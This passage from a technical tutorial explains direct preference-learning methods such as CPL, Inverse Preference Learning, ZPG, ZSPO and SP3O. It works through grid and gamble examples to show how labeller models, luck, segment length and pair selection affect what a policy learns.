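At the fork with α = 1, the advantages become −0.313 for B and −1.313 for A. Their difference is still 1, and the corresponding probabilities are 0.731 and 0.269. CPL can therefore replace every advantage in the regret model with a log-probability from the policy:

loss = −log σ(α Σ_preferred γ^t log π(a|s) − α Σ_rejected γ^t log π(a|s))

Here γ is the discount factor and t counts the steps. Each term is already the advantage of one action, so no values have to cancel. The segments can start in different states and stop before the attempt ends, and the derivation doesn't need deterministic transitions. Hejna and colleagues show that DPO is the special case in which each segment is a single action and both start from the same state.

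Learning the policy also ensures that the advantages it implies are optimal for some reward, because a policy's probabilities always add up to 1. A network that learned advantages directly could produce numbers that don't correspond to any reward. With unlimited comparisons from labellers who follow the regret model, CPL recovers the optimal policy for the labellers' own reward. It also assumes that the designer knows the discount factor behind their judgements, which would be hard to establish with real people.

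Hejna and colleagues tested CPL on six simulated robot-arm tasks. They trained policies to a success rate of about 50%, recorded their behaviour and cut the recordings into 64-step segments. When the policy received numerical measurements and each segment appeared in only one comparison, CPL outperformed the earlier methods on five of the six tasks. With camera images instead, CPL and the main two-stage method it was compared with did about equally well.

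A program produced these verdicts from each segment's regret, which it estimated using an expert agent. The experiment therefore shows that CPL can learn efficiently when its assumption about labellers is true, but doesn't test that assumption. The two-stage method used the same verdicts and learned an approximate advantage as its reward, so basing the verdicts on regret didn't obviously handicap it.

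### Storing the reward in a Q-function

Hejna and Sadigh (2023), in *Inverse Preference Learning*, remove the reward network but keep reinforcement learning. Many reinforcement learning algorithms already train a Q-function, a network that estimates the return from taking an action and then following the current policy. It satisfies the Bellman equation, which states that Q is the immediate reward plus the discounted average value of the next state. Rearranging the equation gives the reward:

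r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ × average V(s′)

For example, the last move on route B has a Q of 9, which is the bonus of 10 for arriving minus the step cost of 1. The move before it has a Q of 8. Subtracting the last move's value from that Q gives 8 − 9 = −1, the reward for a move with a step cost of 1. For a fixed policy, each Q-function corresponds to exactly one reward function, so a separate reward network would duplicate information.

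Inverse Preference Learning puts these implied rewards into the Bradley–Terry model and adjusts the Q-function to fit the labelled preferences. It then updates the estimate of V, repeats both steps, and extracts a policy that favours actions whose Q is high relative to V. Like DPO, the method assumes that labellers compare summed rewards. Unlike the DPO derivation for trajectories, it averages over next states explicitly and doesn't need terms to cancel along the trajectory.

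A further term in the loss penalises large implied rewards. Without it, the Q-function could grow without limit, because adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change the predicted preference between two segments of equal length. On one dataset from a simulated hopping robot, removing the term cut the policy's normalised score from 74 to 10.

On six of eight datasets with human verdicts, the method roughly matched or beat Hejna and Sadigh's own two-stage version. On another hopping dataset, it scored 75, against 103 for the two-stage version. Its results varied less between training runs, and its networks had about 20% fewer parameters. The reduction is small because the method still trains a Q-function, a value function and a policy. Hejna and Sadigh report that learning can be unstable because the implied reward keeps changing while the policy adapts to it.

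### Imitating the preferred segment

A policy can be trained on comparisons without any of the assumptions so far. An, Zuo and colleagues assume only that a good policy acts more like the preferred segment than the rejected one (*Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling*, 2023). They were concerned that people may focus on a few moments in a segment and ignore the rest, in which case no sum of rewards would explain the choices people make.

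They define the distance between a policy and a segment step by step. In each state of the segment, the program compares the action recorded there with the actions that the policy would take. For a robot arm, the distance is the gap between the two sets of motor commands. The average over all steps is the distance to the segment, d. The policy's score for one verdict is

score = log σ(d(rejected) − d(preferred))

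Moving away from both segments by the same amount leaves this score unchanged, so a policy could drift away from everything in the data. An and colleagues multiply the distance to the rejected segment by a number λ between 0 and 1, which penalizes drifting away from both segments. Hejna and colleagues adapted this for CPL by multiplying the log-probabilities of the rejected segment by λ. In the example with three exits, α = 1 and λ = 0.5 give a loss of 0.50 for the policy that mostly takes B and 0.75 for the policy that mostly takes the third exit.

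The full method of An and colleagues also trains a second network, a preference predictor, which takes two whole segments and outputs the probability that a person would prefer each. Designers usually have few human verdicts but many unlabelled recordings, so the predictor supplies the missing verdicts. An extra training term pushes its output towards 50% when two segments overlap almost completely, since a person could hardly tell them apart.

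The program then turns each prediction into a definite winner, so a predicted preference of 73.1% for B has the same effect as a unanimous one. If we apply the score to the fork, counting a matching move as distance 0 and any other move as distance 1, the optimal policy always takes B. An and colleagues acknowledge that their method models neither labelling errors nor the predictor's confidence.

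The method performed well despite ignoring confidence. With 100 to 500 human judgments per task, it averaged a normalised score of 78.8 on six datasets of simulated walking, running and hopping, compared with 67.8 for the better of two methods with a reward model. The gap was larger, 75.7 to 48.0, when a simulated hand with 24 joint controls had to manipulate a pen. Methods given the true reward scored at most 52.6 on the pen task.

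An and colleagues suggest that the competing methods had trouble estimating values for so many combinations of movements. If so, much of the gain came from avoiding value functions, and learning the reward may not have been the main problem. Results for the pen varied widely between runs.

### Is the reward still there?

One objection is that direct methods merely hide the reward inside the policy. A language model is described in the original DPO paper's subtitle as "secretly a reward model". Rafailov and colleagues prove that log-ratios can represent every reward that the Bradley–Terry model can distinguish. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues add that DPO and the two-stage route have the same optimal policy even if the Bradley–Terry model describes the verdicts badly, as long as a best-fitting finite reward exists.

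The objection also applies to IPO. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) writes IPO as the usual penalised objective with the average win probability as its reward. CPL implies an advantage for every action, and Inverse Preference Learning computes its rewards explicitly during training.

Experimental evidence also supports the objection. Rafailov and colleagues (2024) generated summaries from a DPO-trained model using beam search, which keeps several partial texts and extends the most probable ones. Their theory implies that this search also maximises the model's implicit reward. Keeping five candidates improved the summaries' win rate, as judged by GPT-4, by 10 to 15%. With more candidates, the summaries became extremely long and the win rate fell. Leaving out the reinforcement learning stage therefore no longer protects against errors in the reward once someone searches hard for high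 scores.

The claim that a policy contains a reward is partly true by definition, because any policy that gives every action some probability is optimal for some reward under the penalised objective. This holds even for a policy that acts at random or was never trained on comparisons. The existence of an implicit reward therefore doesn't show what the policy learned. A more useful test checks whether that reward ranks behaviour outside the training data as the labellers would.

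An implicit reward also doesn't carry over to a changed environment the way a written one does. In a task with many steps, each log-ratio combines the reward for a move with the value of the state it leads to. If someone later blocks a passage with a wall, the old log-ratios still favour moves towards that passage.

The objection is thus right about the mathematics of most direct methods, but removing the reward network and the reinforcement learning stage, as DPO, IPO and CPL do, can still help or hurt in practice. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) constructs two small problems with three actions each, in which the networks can't represent every possible solution. The two-stage route finds a better policy in the first, where DPO stays at the reference policy, but DPO finds the better policy in the second.

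Every method still assumes a link between verdicts and a score, but the link differs between methods. The table shows each method applied to the same verdicts at the fork, with a uniform reference policy, every strength parameter set to 1 and λ omitted.

| Method | What the verdicts reflect | Networks in training | B's probability if 73.1% of verdicts favour B | B's probability if all do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
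| Two-stage route | Summed reward | Reward model, policy and often a value function | 0.731 | Approaches 1 if the reward model fits perfectly |
| DPO | Summed reward | Policy | 0.731 | Approaches 1 |
| IPO | Chance of beating a random alternative | Policy | 0.558 | 0.622 |
| CPL | Regret | Policy | 0.731 | Approaches 1 |
| Inverse Preference Learning | Summed reward, with a preference for small rewards | Q-function, value function and policy | Below 0.731 | Below 1 |
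| An and colleagues | Similarity to the policy that the labeller wants | Preference predictor and policy | 1 | 1 |

The same evidence can therefore produce a robot that takes route B slightly more than half the time or one that always takes it. The labellers haven't said which they want, so the designer decides by choosing a loss and a strength parameter, much as the designer of a written reward had to choose w.

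## What goes wrong when outcomes depend on luck?

DPO's derivation for whole trajectories doesn't hold when transitions are random, as in many physical tasks, where wheels slip and wind pushes drones off course. In such a *stochastic environment*, the same action in the same state can have different outcomes, so a good result may come from luck rather than a good decision.

Suppose a robot has two actions. The safe action always returns 0. The gamble returns +3 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, so its average return is 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 10 = −2.2. A robot trained for a high average return should never gamble.

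Suppose Bradley–Terry labellers compare one run of each action. They prefer the gamble 95.3% of the time when it succeeds and almost never when it fails, so overall they choose the gamble in 0.6 × 0.953 ≈ 57% of comparisons.

The DPO loss contains only the probabilities of the actions, and the action is the same whether or not the gamble paid off. Lucky runs raise the probability of gambling and unlucky runs lower it, but lucky runs are more common. With a uniform reference policy and β = 1, the loss is lowest when the policy gambles 57% of the time. The policy that maximises average return minus the penalty gambles only 10% of the time. Weakening the penalty to β = 0.1 makes the error worse, because DPO's optimum then gambles 95% of the time, while the policy that maximises the penalised return almost never does. Collecting more comparisons doesn't help, since these are the optima for unlimited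 data.

The error comes from the shape of the logistic curve. Against a safe run, a gain of 3 raises the gamble's chance of winning from 50% to 95%, while a loss of 10 can only lower it from 50% to 0. The loss is more than three times as large as the gain but affects the labellers' choices only slightly more. More careful labellers would make the error worse, because the gamble would win 60% of comparisons if they never made a mistake. If they were so unreliable that every return counted for only a tenth of its size, the gamble would win just 45%, because the curve is almost straight for small differences.

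A reward model can avoid the problem if its inputs include the outcome. It can then learn a score of +3 for success and −10 for failure, and the reinforcement learning stage averages these scores over many runs. CPL avoids the problem by assuming that labellers judge regret. The gamble has a regret of 2.2 however it turns out, so such labellers would choose it only 10% of the time. But to judge this way, they would have to ignore the outcome they had just watched.

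If labellers prefer the gamble more often than not, gambling is the right choice for IPO, which favours options that win comparisons. It is a mistake only if the goal is a high average return, as it is for the methods below.

### Recovering the average from repeated verdicts

The repair is to estimate how much better one run was than the other before averaging over luck. Suppose many labellers judge the same pair of runs, and a fraction p of them prefers the gamble. Inverting the logistic function gives the difference in return:

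difference = log(p / (1 − p))

If the gamble paid off in this pair, p is 0.953 and the difference is 3. If it failed, p is 0.000045 and the difference is −10. Averaging the differences over many pairs gives 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × (−10) = −2.2, which is correct. Each p must be inverted before averaging, because pooling all the verdicts first gives p = 0.57, and inverting that gives +0.29, which has the wrong sign.

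This is why the repair needs repeated verdicts on the same pair. A single verdict gives p = 0 or p = 1, for which the formula gives an infinite difference. A program can cap the estimate, for example by counting a unanimous verdict as a difference of 10, the largest possible between the two actions. But there is a 62% chance that ten labellers will all prefer a successful gamble, and the program then records a difference of 10 instead of 3.

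| Labellers per pair | Estimated value of the gamble, averaged over unlimited pairs |
|---|---|
| 1 | +1.4 |
| 10 | +0.2 |
| 100 | −2.1 |
| Unlimited | −2.2 |

With ten labellers per pair, the gamble still looks slightly better than the safe action, however many pairs they judge.

### Nudging the whole policy

*Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference*, by Qining Zhang and Lei Ying, builds a training algorithm, ZPG, on this repair. "Zeroth-order" means that the algorithm estimates a slope by comparing values at two points, without calculating a derivative. Each update has five steps:

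1. Choose a random direction v in the space of the policy's d parameters, and move a small distance μ along it to get a perturbed policy.
2. Run the current policy and the perturbed policy N times each, and pair up the trajectories.
3. Ask M labellers about each pair, and record the fraction that prefers the perturbed policy's trajectory. Cap fractions that are too close to 0 or 1.
4. Convert each fraction into a difference in return and average the N differences. The result estimates how much more the perturbed policy earns.
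5. Multiply this average by d/μ and by a learning rate, and move the current policy's parameters by that amount along v. A negative average moves them the opposite way.

Suppose the robot's policy has a single parameter, the probability of gambling, which is currently 0.5. The policy's average return is −1.1. Raising the probability to 0.6 lowers the average return to −1.32. Dividing the change in return, −0.22, by the change in probability, 0.1, gives a slope of −2.2, so the update makes the robot gamble less.

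ZPG compares whole policies, so it doesn't need to identify which action led to a good result. The return can be any function of a trajectory, not just a sum of rewards for each step. ZPG does require the probability of a labeller's preference to be a function of the difference in return, called the *link function*. This can be the logistic function of the Bradley–Terry model or another function, but the designer has to know which one describes the labellers.

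Zhang and Ying also describe a version that perturbs only a few parameters at a time, such as one layer of a network. It has the same theoretical guarantee, and several machines can test different perturbations in parallel.

### How many verdicts does it take?

The guarantee concerns the *gradient*, which measures how steeply the average return changes as the parameters change. At a peak, the gradient is zero. If H is the number of steps in an attempt and T is the number of updates, then the expected squared size of the gradient is at most a constant times

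Hd/T + d²√(log M)/√M + Hd√d/√N

The term Hd/T is the error from stopping after a limited number of updates, and doubling T halves it. The term with M is the error from estimating a preference probability from a limited number of labellers. This is the kind of error behind the wrong sign in the example with ten labellers, and neither more updates nor more pairs will reduce it. The term with N is the error from luck in the sampled trajectories, and quadrupling the number of pairs halves it.

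Making the nudge size μ smaller improves the approximation of the local slope but magnifies errors in the verdicts, because the algorithm divides by μ.

To bring every term below a target ε, T has to grow in proportion to d, M to d⁴ and N to d³, ignoring logarithms. The total number of verdicts is the product of all three, which gives a bound proportional to

d⁸H³/ε⁵ × log(d/ε)

Doubling the number of parameters therefore multiplies the bound by about 256. For a network with 6,000 parameters, d⁸ alone is about 10³⁰. The bound describes the worst case, and Zhang and Ying later used only about 100,000 verdicts per training run to train simulated robots with networks of about this size. The theory shows that the method converges but is little help in estimating how much labelling to budget for.

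ZPG is also guaranteed only to approach a point where the slope is nearly zero. This may be a local peak, where every small change makes the policy worse even though a much better policy exists elsewhere. Zhang and Ying consider this the best guarantee possible for such general problems without stronger assumptions. In their test on a 5×5 grid with unreliable movement, ZPG reached an average return of 1.9, compared with −4.1 for ordinary DPO.

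### When the link function is unknown

Choosing the wrong link function can bring back the original error. Suppose labellers follow the Bradley–Terry model but answer at random 10% of the time, as Christiano and colleagues assumed. The share who prefer a successful gamble falls from 95.3% to 90.7%, and the share who prefer a failed one rises from almost zero to 5%. A designer who doesn't know about the random answers and inverts the ordinary logistic function gets differences of 2.3 and −2.9. These average 0.6 × 2.3 − 0.4 × 2.9 = +0.2, so the gamble looks good again, even with unlimited labellers.

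*Provable Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with an Unknown Link Function* (Zhang and Ying, 2025) proposed a method that doesn't need the link function. Zhang and Ying called it Zeroth-Order Sign Policy Optimization (ZSPO) and renamed it Sign-SZPO in the version published in 2026.

ZSPO also perturbs the policy in a random direction v, but it estimates only which of the two policies is better. Each labeller sees a batch of D trajectories from the current policy and another batch of D from the perturbed one, and picks the batch with the better average. ZSPO takes a majority vote over N such pairs of batches. The parameters move along v if the perturbed policy wins, and in the opposite direction otherwise. The step length doesn't depend on the size of the majority.

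The sign of the difference is enough because a small nudge along v improves the policy exactly when v points at least partly uphill. Each correct vote therefore moves the policy partly uphill, and the sideways components cancel over many random directions.

ZSPO assumes that a larger difference in average return always makes labellers more likely to prefer the batch with the higher return, and that the order of the two batches doesn't affect the verdict. The link function must also be smooth, with a positive slope at zero, so that labellers can detect small differences at least some of the time.

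### Majorities can be wrong too

Without the link function, ZSPO can't detect that a gamble's rare failures are worse than its successes are good. If D = 1 in the earlier example, a policy that gambles slightly more often wins slightly more than half of its comparisons. The majority vote then pushes the robot towards gambling, and a larger N makes this mistake more certain.

Batches help because labellers average some of the outcomes before they choose. If they compare two gambles with two safe actions, one failed gamble is enough to make the gambling batch worse. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the gambling batch wins 36% of comparisons, down from 57% for single runs.

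Luck can also make a good policy look bad. In *Sign-SZPO*, Zhang and Ying compare a policy that always earns 1 with a rival that earns 2 with probability x. Otherwise, the rival takes a gamble that returns 5 with probability 0.2 and nothing the rest of the time. The rival's average return is 1 + x, so it is at least as good as the first policy. Yet with x = 0.1, labellers who never make a mistake would prefer a single run of the rival only 28% of the time. The rival wins more than half of its comparisons only if x is above 0.375, or above 0.277 if the labellers follow the Bradley–Terry model.

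They use the term *distinguishability* for the smallest difference in value at which such comparisons reliably favour the better of two policies. This difference shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√D as the batch size D grows. It is zero for labellers with a linear link function, whose average verdict always favours the better policy.

Sharper labellers detect small differences with fewer votes, but their link function is closer to a step, so a large loss counts for no more than a small one. Asking many people about the same pair and keeping only the majority verdict has the same effect. In the first example, this would raise the gamble's share of wins from 57% towards 60%. Repeated verdicts help ZPG because it uses the exact fraction of labellers who agree, but ZSPO discards that information.

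Under the Bradley–Terry model, and ignoring logarithms, Zhang and Ying bound the expected size of ZSPO's gradient by a constant times

√(Hd/T) + √d/N^(1/4) + √(Hd)/D^(1/4)

To keep this bound fixed as the policy grows, T must increase in proportion to d, and N in proportion to d². The number of verdicts then grows with the cube of the number of parameters instead of the eighth power. However, D must also grow with d², and a single labeller has to judge the average quality of each batch. Zhang and Ying acknowledge that people can't accurately average many trajectories.

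In Zhang and Ying's experiments, each batch contained a single trajectory, and ZSPO still performed well. They suggest this was because the tasks were regular enough or the policies were still far from optimal. The experiments therefore don't show how ZSPO would perform on a gamble like the one in the first example.

### Updating from the size of the difference

Each ZPG or ZSPO update tests only one random direction, which makes learning slow when a policy has thousands of parameters. An ordinary gradient gives the slope in every direction at once. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) derived a gradient that uses only differences between rewards in *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization*. Their method, P3O, was designed for language models and treats a whole response as one action.

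For each prompt, the model generates two responses, y₁ and y₂. The update follows the direction

½ × (r(y₁) − r(y₂)) × ∇log(π(y₁)/π(y₂))

∇ marks the gradient, so the last factor is the change in parameters that most quickly makes y₁ more probable relative to y₂. The difference in reward determines how far to move and which way. Adding a constant to both rewards does not change the update, just as it has no effect in the Bradley–Terry model, but PPO can produce different policies from two reward models that differ only by such a constant. P3O also needs no value function.

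The update handles the gamble correctly because it is proportional to the difference in reward. A loss of 10 pushes the policy away from gambling more than three times as hard as a gain of 3 pushes it towards gambling, and the average update corresponds to a reward difference of −2.2. The DPO loss counts each verdict as a single win or loss, regardless of the amount at stake.

P3O isn't a direct method, however, because it takes the differences from a trained reward model. *SP3O* (Segment Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization; Assmus, Zhang and Ying, August 2026) removes the reward model and extends the method to tasks with many steps and random outcomes. It obtains the differences as ZPG does, by asking several labellers about the same pair and inverting the logistic function.

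### Segments, importance weights and clipping

In each round, SP3O runs the current policy and cuts the resulting trajectories into segments of equal length. It then samples pairs of segments, which don't have to start in the same state, and collects M verdicts on each pair. The policy that produced the segments is also the reference policy for that round, so unlike DPO's reference policy, it changes during training.

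The program can use the same verdicts for several updates, but after the first update the policy no longer matches the one that produced the segments. *Importance weights* correct for this. The weight of a segment is the product, over its steps, of

π(a|s) / π_ref(a|s)

The program gives a recorded segment more weight if its actions are more probable under the current policy than under the one that generated it, and less weight if they are less probable. The environment's probabilities cancel out of this weight because a gust of wind, for example, is equally likely under both policies once the robot has taken the same action in the same state. The program therefore doesn't need a model of the environment's randomness.

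Suppose the reference policy gambles half the time and a candidate new policy gambles a quarter of the time. Under the new policy, a gamble has a weight of 0.25/0.5 = 0.5, and a safe action has a weight of 0.75/0.5 = 1.5. SP3O applies the new policy's weight to the first segment of each pair and the previous policy's weight to the second. At the first update, the previous policy is the reference policy, so the second weight is 1.

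| First segment | Second segment | Share of pairs | Average difference | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble | Safe | 0.25 | −2.2 | 0.5 | −0.275 |
| Safe | Gamble | 0.25 | +2.2 | 1.5 | +0.825 |
| Same action | Same action | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 or 1.5 | 0 |

The contributions add up to 0.55, which is exactly how much the average return improves with less gambling, from −1.1 to −0.55. The program has estimated the new policy's advantage without running that policy. The weights also change smoothly with the policy's parameters, so ordinary calculus gives the gradient without random nudges.

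Importance weights become unreliable when the policies differ too much. If each of 20 actions is 1.5 times as probable as before, the segment's weight is more than 3,000, and one lucky segment can dominate the update. SP3O therefore uses *clipping*, which limits each step's ratio to a range such as 0.8 to 1.2. The loss takes the lower of the clipped and unclipped estimates, so the policy gains little from moving far outside this range before the next round of comparisons.

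Assmus and colleagues prove that, when the current policy equals the reference policy, the gradient from segment comparisons points in the same direction as the gradient for the whole task. The match is only approximate once the policy moves away from the reference. The proof assumes that the differences in value are known exactly, so it doesn't cover errors from having few labellers. It also covers only the direction of one update and doesn't establish a convergence rate like the one for ZPG.

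### What the labellers have to do

A segment may end before an action's consequences are visible. SP3O therefore assumes that labellers add up the discounted rewards in the segment, then estimate what the policy they are watching would earn from the final action onwards. This estimate can be wrong by a limited amount.

The assumption lies between summed reward and regret, because labellers look beyond the end of the segment but don't need to know the best possible policy. Comparing the earlier clips of the grid robot moving towards the goal and away from it, they prefer the first if this particular robot usually reaches the goal from the closer square. If the robot always wanders until time runs out, the two clips may be equally good.

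This kind of judgement could also remove some of the luck. If a clip ends just as the robot commits to the gamble, a labeller who understands the odds will value it at −2.2. But in the robot experiments, the simulated labellers didn't estimate the future because the program gave them the rewards that the robot went on to earn in the recorded run, which reflected any good or bad luck.

| Method | What labellers compare | Link function | Where averaging over luck happens |
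|---|---|---|---|
| DPO for trajectories | Returns of two trajectories from the same starting state | Logistic | Nowhere |
| ZPG | Returns of two trajectories | Any increasing function that the designer knows | In the program, after it inverts repeated verdicts |
| ZSPO | Average returns of two batches | Unknown, but increasing and symmetric | In the labeller's judgement of each batch |
| SP3O | Rewards in two segments, plus the policy's expected future return | Logistic | In the program, and in the labeller's estimate of the future |

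P3O doesn't appear in the table because its reward model supplies the differences.

ZPG and SP3O treat disagreement between labellers as random error around a shared opinion. If 5% of people dislike risk and everyone else ignores it, a 95% majority reflects the mix of people, not a difference of 3 in return. Asking one person 50 times wouldn't solve the problem, because they would remember their earlier answer.

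Repeating each comparison also requires many verdicts. SP3O's robot experiments used 50 per pair. With attempts of 1,000 steps and segments of 20, this comes to 112,500 verdicts for a single update. A program supplied all of them. In a test on language models, Assmus and colleagues used one verdict per pair and set every difference to +1 or −1. This is safer for text, where adding a word always has the same result, but it would give the gamble an average score of 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2.

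## Which behaviours should be compared?

The methods described so far start with a given set of pairs. The choice of pairs limits what a robot can learn, much as the choice of features limits a hand-written reward. The designer first has to decide how much behaviour each pair should show.

### Actions, segments and whole attempts

If ties aren't allowed, a verdict has two possible values, so it carries at most one bit of information, however long the judge watches. Comparing two 40-step attempts on the grid means watching 80 steps for one verdict. Cutting the same recordings into 4-step clips gives ten verdicts, and comparing single moves gives 40. Assmus and colleagues add that short clips are easier to judge, since few people could compare two hours-long car journeys.

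In the SP3O robot experiments, every method that compared whole attempts had at most 45 pairs per update. With attempts of 1,000 steps, SP3O could instead show the judge 2,250 pairs of 20-step segments for the same total number of steps. At the longest attempt length, SP3O beat the other methods in all three environments with at least one of the three segment lengths tested. Some of that lead may come from getting 50 times as many verdicts for the same viewing time.

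Shorter units also make it clearer which step mattered. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) notes that a DPO loss on whole attempts gives every intermediate action the same supervision, whatever it contributed. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language-model agents, recommends pairing two actions taken on the same web page, one that passed a check and one that failed. It cites a measurement in which pairing whole runs lowered the success rate by about 6.5%, because most steps in a failed run are usually correct.

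Single actions are harder to judge, however, because the judge has to work out where each one leads, as when comparing a turn towards the puddle with a turn away from it. Vatsa, Xie and Jin (2026), in *RoDiF*, consider judging every action too laborious for people, so they ask for verdicts on whole attempts instead.

| Unit | Verdicts from 80 steps of viewing | What the judge has to predict | What the verdict leaves open |
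|---|---|---|---|
| Single action | 40 | Everything that follows the action | Nothing about which action mattered |
| 4-step segment | 10 | What happens after the clip | Which of 4 moves mattered |
| 40-step attempt | 1 | Nothing | Which of 40 moves mattered |

### Segments can be too short or too long

Assmus and colleagues analyse this trade-off for a judge who adds up the rewards in a segment and estimates what the robot will earn afterwards. Suppose the estimate can be wrong by at most ν, each segment has L steps, and the judge watches N steps in total. With probability 1 − δ, the error in the estimated value of the policy is at most

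√(L log(2/δ) / N) / (1 − γ) + γ^(L−1) × ν

where γ is the discount factor. The first term is the error from luck. It grows with L because longer segments leave fewer of them to average. The second term is the judge's error about the future, which shrinks with L because discounting reduces the weight of whatever comes after a long segment.

For example, let every reward lie between 0 and 1, with γ = 0.9, N = 10,000, ν = 2 and δ = 0.05. A policy's value can then be at most 10.

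| Segment length | Error from luck | Error from the judge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19 | 2.00 | 2.19 |
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.77 | 1.38 |
| 23 | 0.92 | 0.20 | 1.12 |
| 100 | 1.92 | 0.00 | 1.92 |

The best segment length here is 23 steps. It rises to 31 if the judge watches four times as many steps in total, because there are then enough segments to average out more of the luck.

Assmus and colleagues also found that the best segment length rose with the viewing budget for a simulated running robot. They tried lengths from 5 to 40 steps with six budgets, the largest 32 times the smallest, and averaged the results over 4,000 runs. As in their other robot experiments, a program supplied the reward the robot received in the rest of each run, so designers can't use the result to determine which length would suit a person.

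### Pairs that start in different states

DPO's loss for trajectories doesn't suit clips that start in different states, because the values of the starting states no longer cancel.

Suppose that in one clip the robot starts one dry square from the goal, steps away and comes back. In another, it starts six squares away and takes two steps towards the goal. Both clips have a total reward of −2. The robot can still earn 9 after the first clip and 6 after the second, so a judge who adds this future reward to each total scores the clips at 7 and 4 and prefers the first one 95% of the time. A method that ignores where the clips started will learn from this preference to step away from the goal.

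Subtracting the values of the starting squares, 9 and 4, leaves −2 for the first clip and 0 for the second, which correctly favours the robot that wasted no steps. CPL, the method based on regret, assumes that the judge has already done this subtraction.

SP3O instead relies on averaging over randomly drawn segments. A good starting square raises the score of whatever the robot does there, whether the move is good or bad, so the effect cancels over many pairs but adds noise when there are few.

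Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing full attempts that begin and end in the same state, as routes A and B do. For such pairs, summed reward and regret predict the same preferences if transitions are deterministic. The researchers accept that comparing full attempts makes it harder to identify which step mattered.

### Pairs of unequal length

Suppose route A has 4 moves and route B has 6. An untrained policy that picks each of four directions with equal probability gives A a log-probability of −5.5 and B one of −8.3, because each move multiplies the route's probability by 1/4. A method that uses these log-probabilities as scores, with a strength parameter of 1, predicts before any training that A will be preferred to B 94% of the time. *Reward-Weighted Preference Optimization for Selective Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses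 scores of this kind to train route planners, comparing the log-probabilities of whole routes without a reference policy.

A reference policy removes the bias at the start of training, when every log-ratio is zero, but the opposite bias can appear as training continues. If the probability of every move on both routes doubles, B's sum rises by 4.2 and A's by only 2.8. With β = 1, the model now predicts that B will win 80% of the time, even though the moves on both routes have improved equally. *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a language model, corrects for this by dividing each sum by the length of the response.

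Dividing by length has its own drawbacks. In DPO's derivation the sum represents the return, and the return per step can rank two routes differently. With w = 3, B has the higher return, 4 against 3, but A has the higher return per step, 0.75 against 0.67. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) reports that adding length normalisation to its method significantly hurt performance on two language benchmarks. Normalisation also effectively reduces β, so this test doesn't show which change caused the drop.

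Some methods compare attempts position by position, so they have to fill the gaps in the shorter one. *Mobile GUI Agent Privacy Personalization with Trajectory Induced Preference Optimization* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in agents that operate phones. A user who cares about privacy may refuse permissions and log out afterwards, which takes more steps than a user who wants convenience would need. Padding the shorter attempt with "no action" steps gave the agent meaningless differences to learn from, and the few steps that concerned privacy had little influence among the many that didn't.

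The remedy ignores positions where the preferred attempt has only padding, and gives more weight to steps that matter for privacy. DPO scored 31.9 on matching the user's privacy preference. Ignoring the padding alone raised the score to 35.5, weighting the steps alone raised it to 38.9, and doing both raised it to 46.2. Task success stayed at about 65%. The weights come from rules that score each category of action, with help from a language model, so the designer is again assigning numbers to individual steps, which comparisons were meant to replace.

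### When the loser made some good moves

Vatsa and colleagues turn a preference between two attempts into a preference between each pair of steps with the same number. They assume that each step in the preferred attempt is probably better than the corresponding step in the other.

Suppose routes A and B share their first move and split on the second, and w is 3, so B is better. A's second move, into the puddle, is a mistake. Its third and fourth moves lead straight to the goal and are as good as any available, yet the assumption implies that both are worse than B's third and fourth moves. B's last two moves have no counterparts in A.

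The ordinary trajectory loss also lowers the probability of A's later moves, but it adds up all the steps before applying the logistic function. Once the policy strongly prefers B's move at the fork, that preference alone can account for the verdict, and the updates to the other moves shrink. If the difference in log-ratios at the fork reaches 3, with β = 1 and no difference elsewhere, the weight of the update falls from 0.5 to 0.05 for every step. With a separate logistic function for each step, the weight falls to 0.05 only at the fork and stays at 0.5 for the two good moves.

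The assumption is more reasonable when the preferred style is present throughout an attempt. In one of the tasks used by Vatsa and colleagues, a robot arm had to pass obstacles on the left, and training raised the share of attempts that did so from 20% to 88%. In another, the arm had to sort blocks in a particular order, and the share rose only from 23% to 38%. The second task also used a different network, so the assumption may not explain the gap. The data took little effort to produce, since the experimenters paired every winner with every loser. In a block-pushing task, ten such pairs were enough to reach 76%.

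Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026) argue in *PAWS* that training on judgments about segments and then relying on estimates for single steps makes it harder to identify the steps that mattered. Their method scores whole segments in both stages and outperformed earlier methods on simulated walking and robot-arm tasks.

### Routes that no pair contains

Suppose the designer removes route B from the grid data and collects only comparisons of A with C, the attempt that wanders for 40 steps. A wins every time. Since A's return is 6 − w and C's is −40, this shows that w is below 46, but not whether it is 1, which makes A the best route, or 3, which makes B the best. The Bradley–Terry model predicts almost certain victory for A in both cases, so a million more verdicts on this pair wouldn't help. Repeated verdicts on A and B would distinguish the two cases.

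*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) describes the same problem for language models. If the comparisons leave out a good response, DPO training does not directly raise its probability, however low the loss becomes.

Training can even make the missing route less probable. Attempt C stays on dry squares, so it may turn away from the puddle at the fork, as B does. The verdicts for A then make this turn less probable, so the robot learns to avoid C's first move even though nobody has judged C.

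### Finding informative pairs

*Active selection* means choosing each pair for what its verdict is likely to reveal. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the information that one verdict gives about w is

p(1 − p) × (difference in wet squares)²

where p is the probability of preferring the first behaviour. For w = 2, the pairs on the grid compare as follows.

| Pair | Difference in wet squares | p | Information about w |
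|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| A and C | 1 | Almost 1 | Almost 0 |
| B and C | 0 | Almost 1 | 0 |
| A and an exact copy of A | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

The best pair to compare is two behaviours that are nearly tied but differ in the quantity the designer wants to learn. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) recommends asking about near-ties. But Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues warn in *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (2026) that people give ambiguous, unconfident answers when two items are nearly identical or entirely dissimilar. Their method chooses questions using a model of the judge that includes this loss of confidence.

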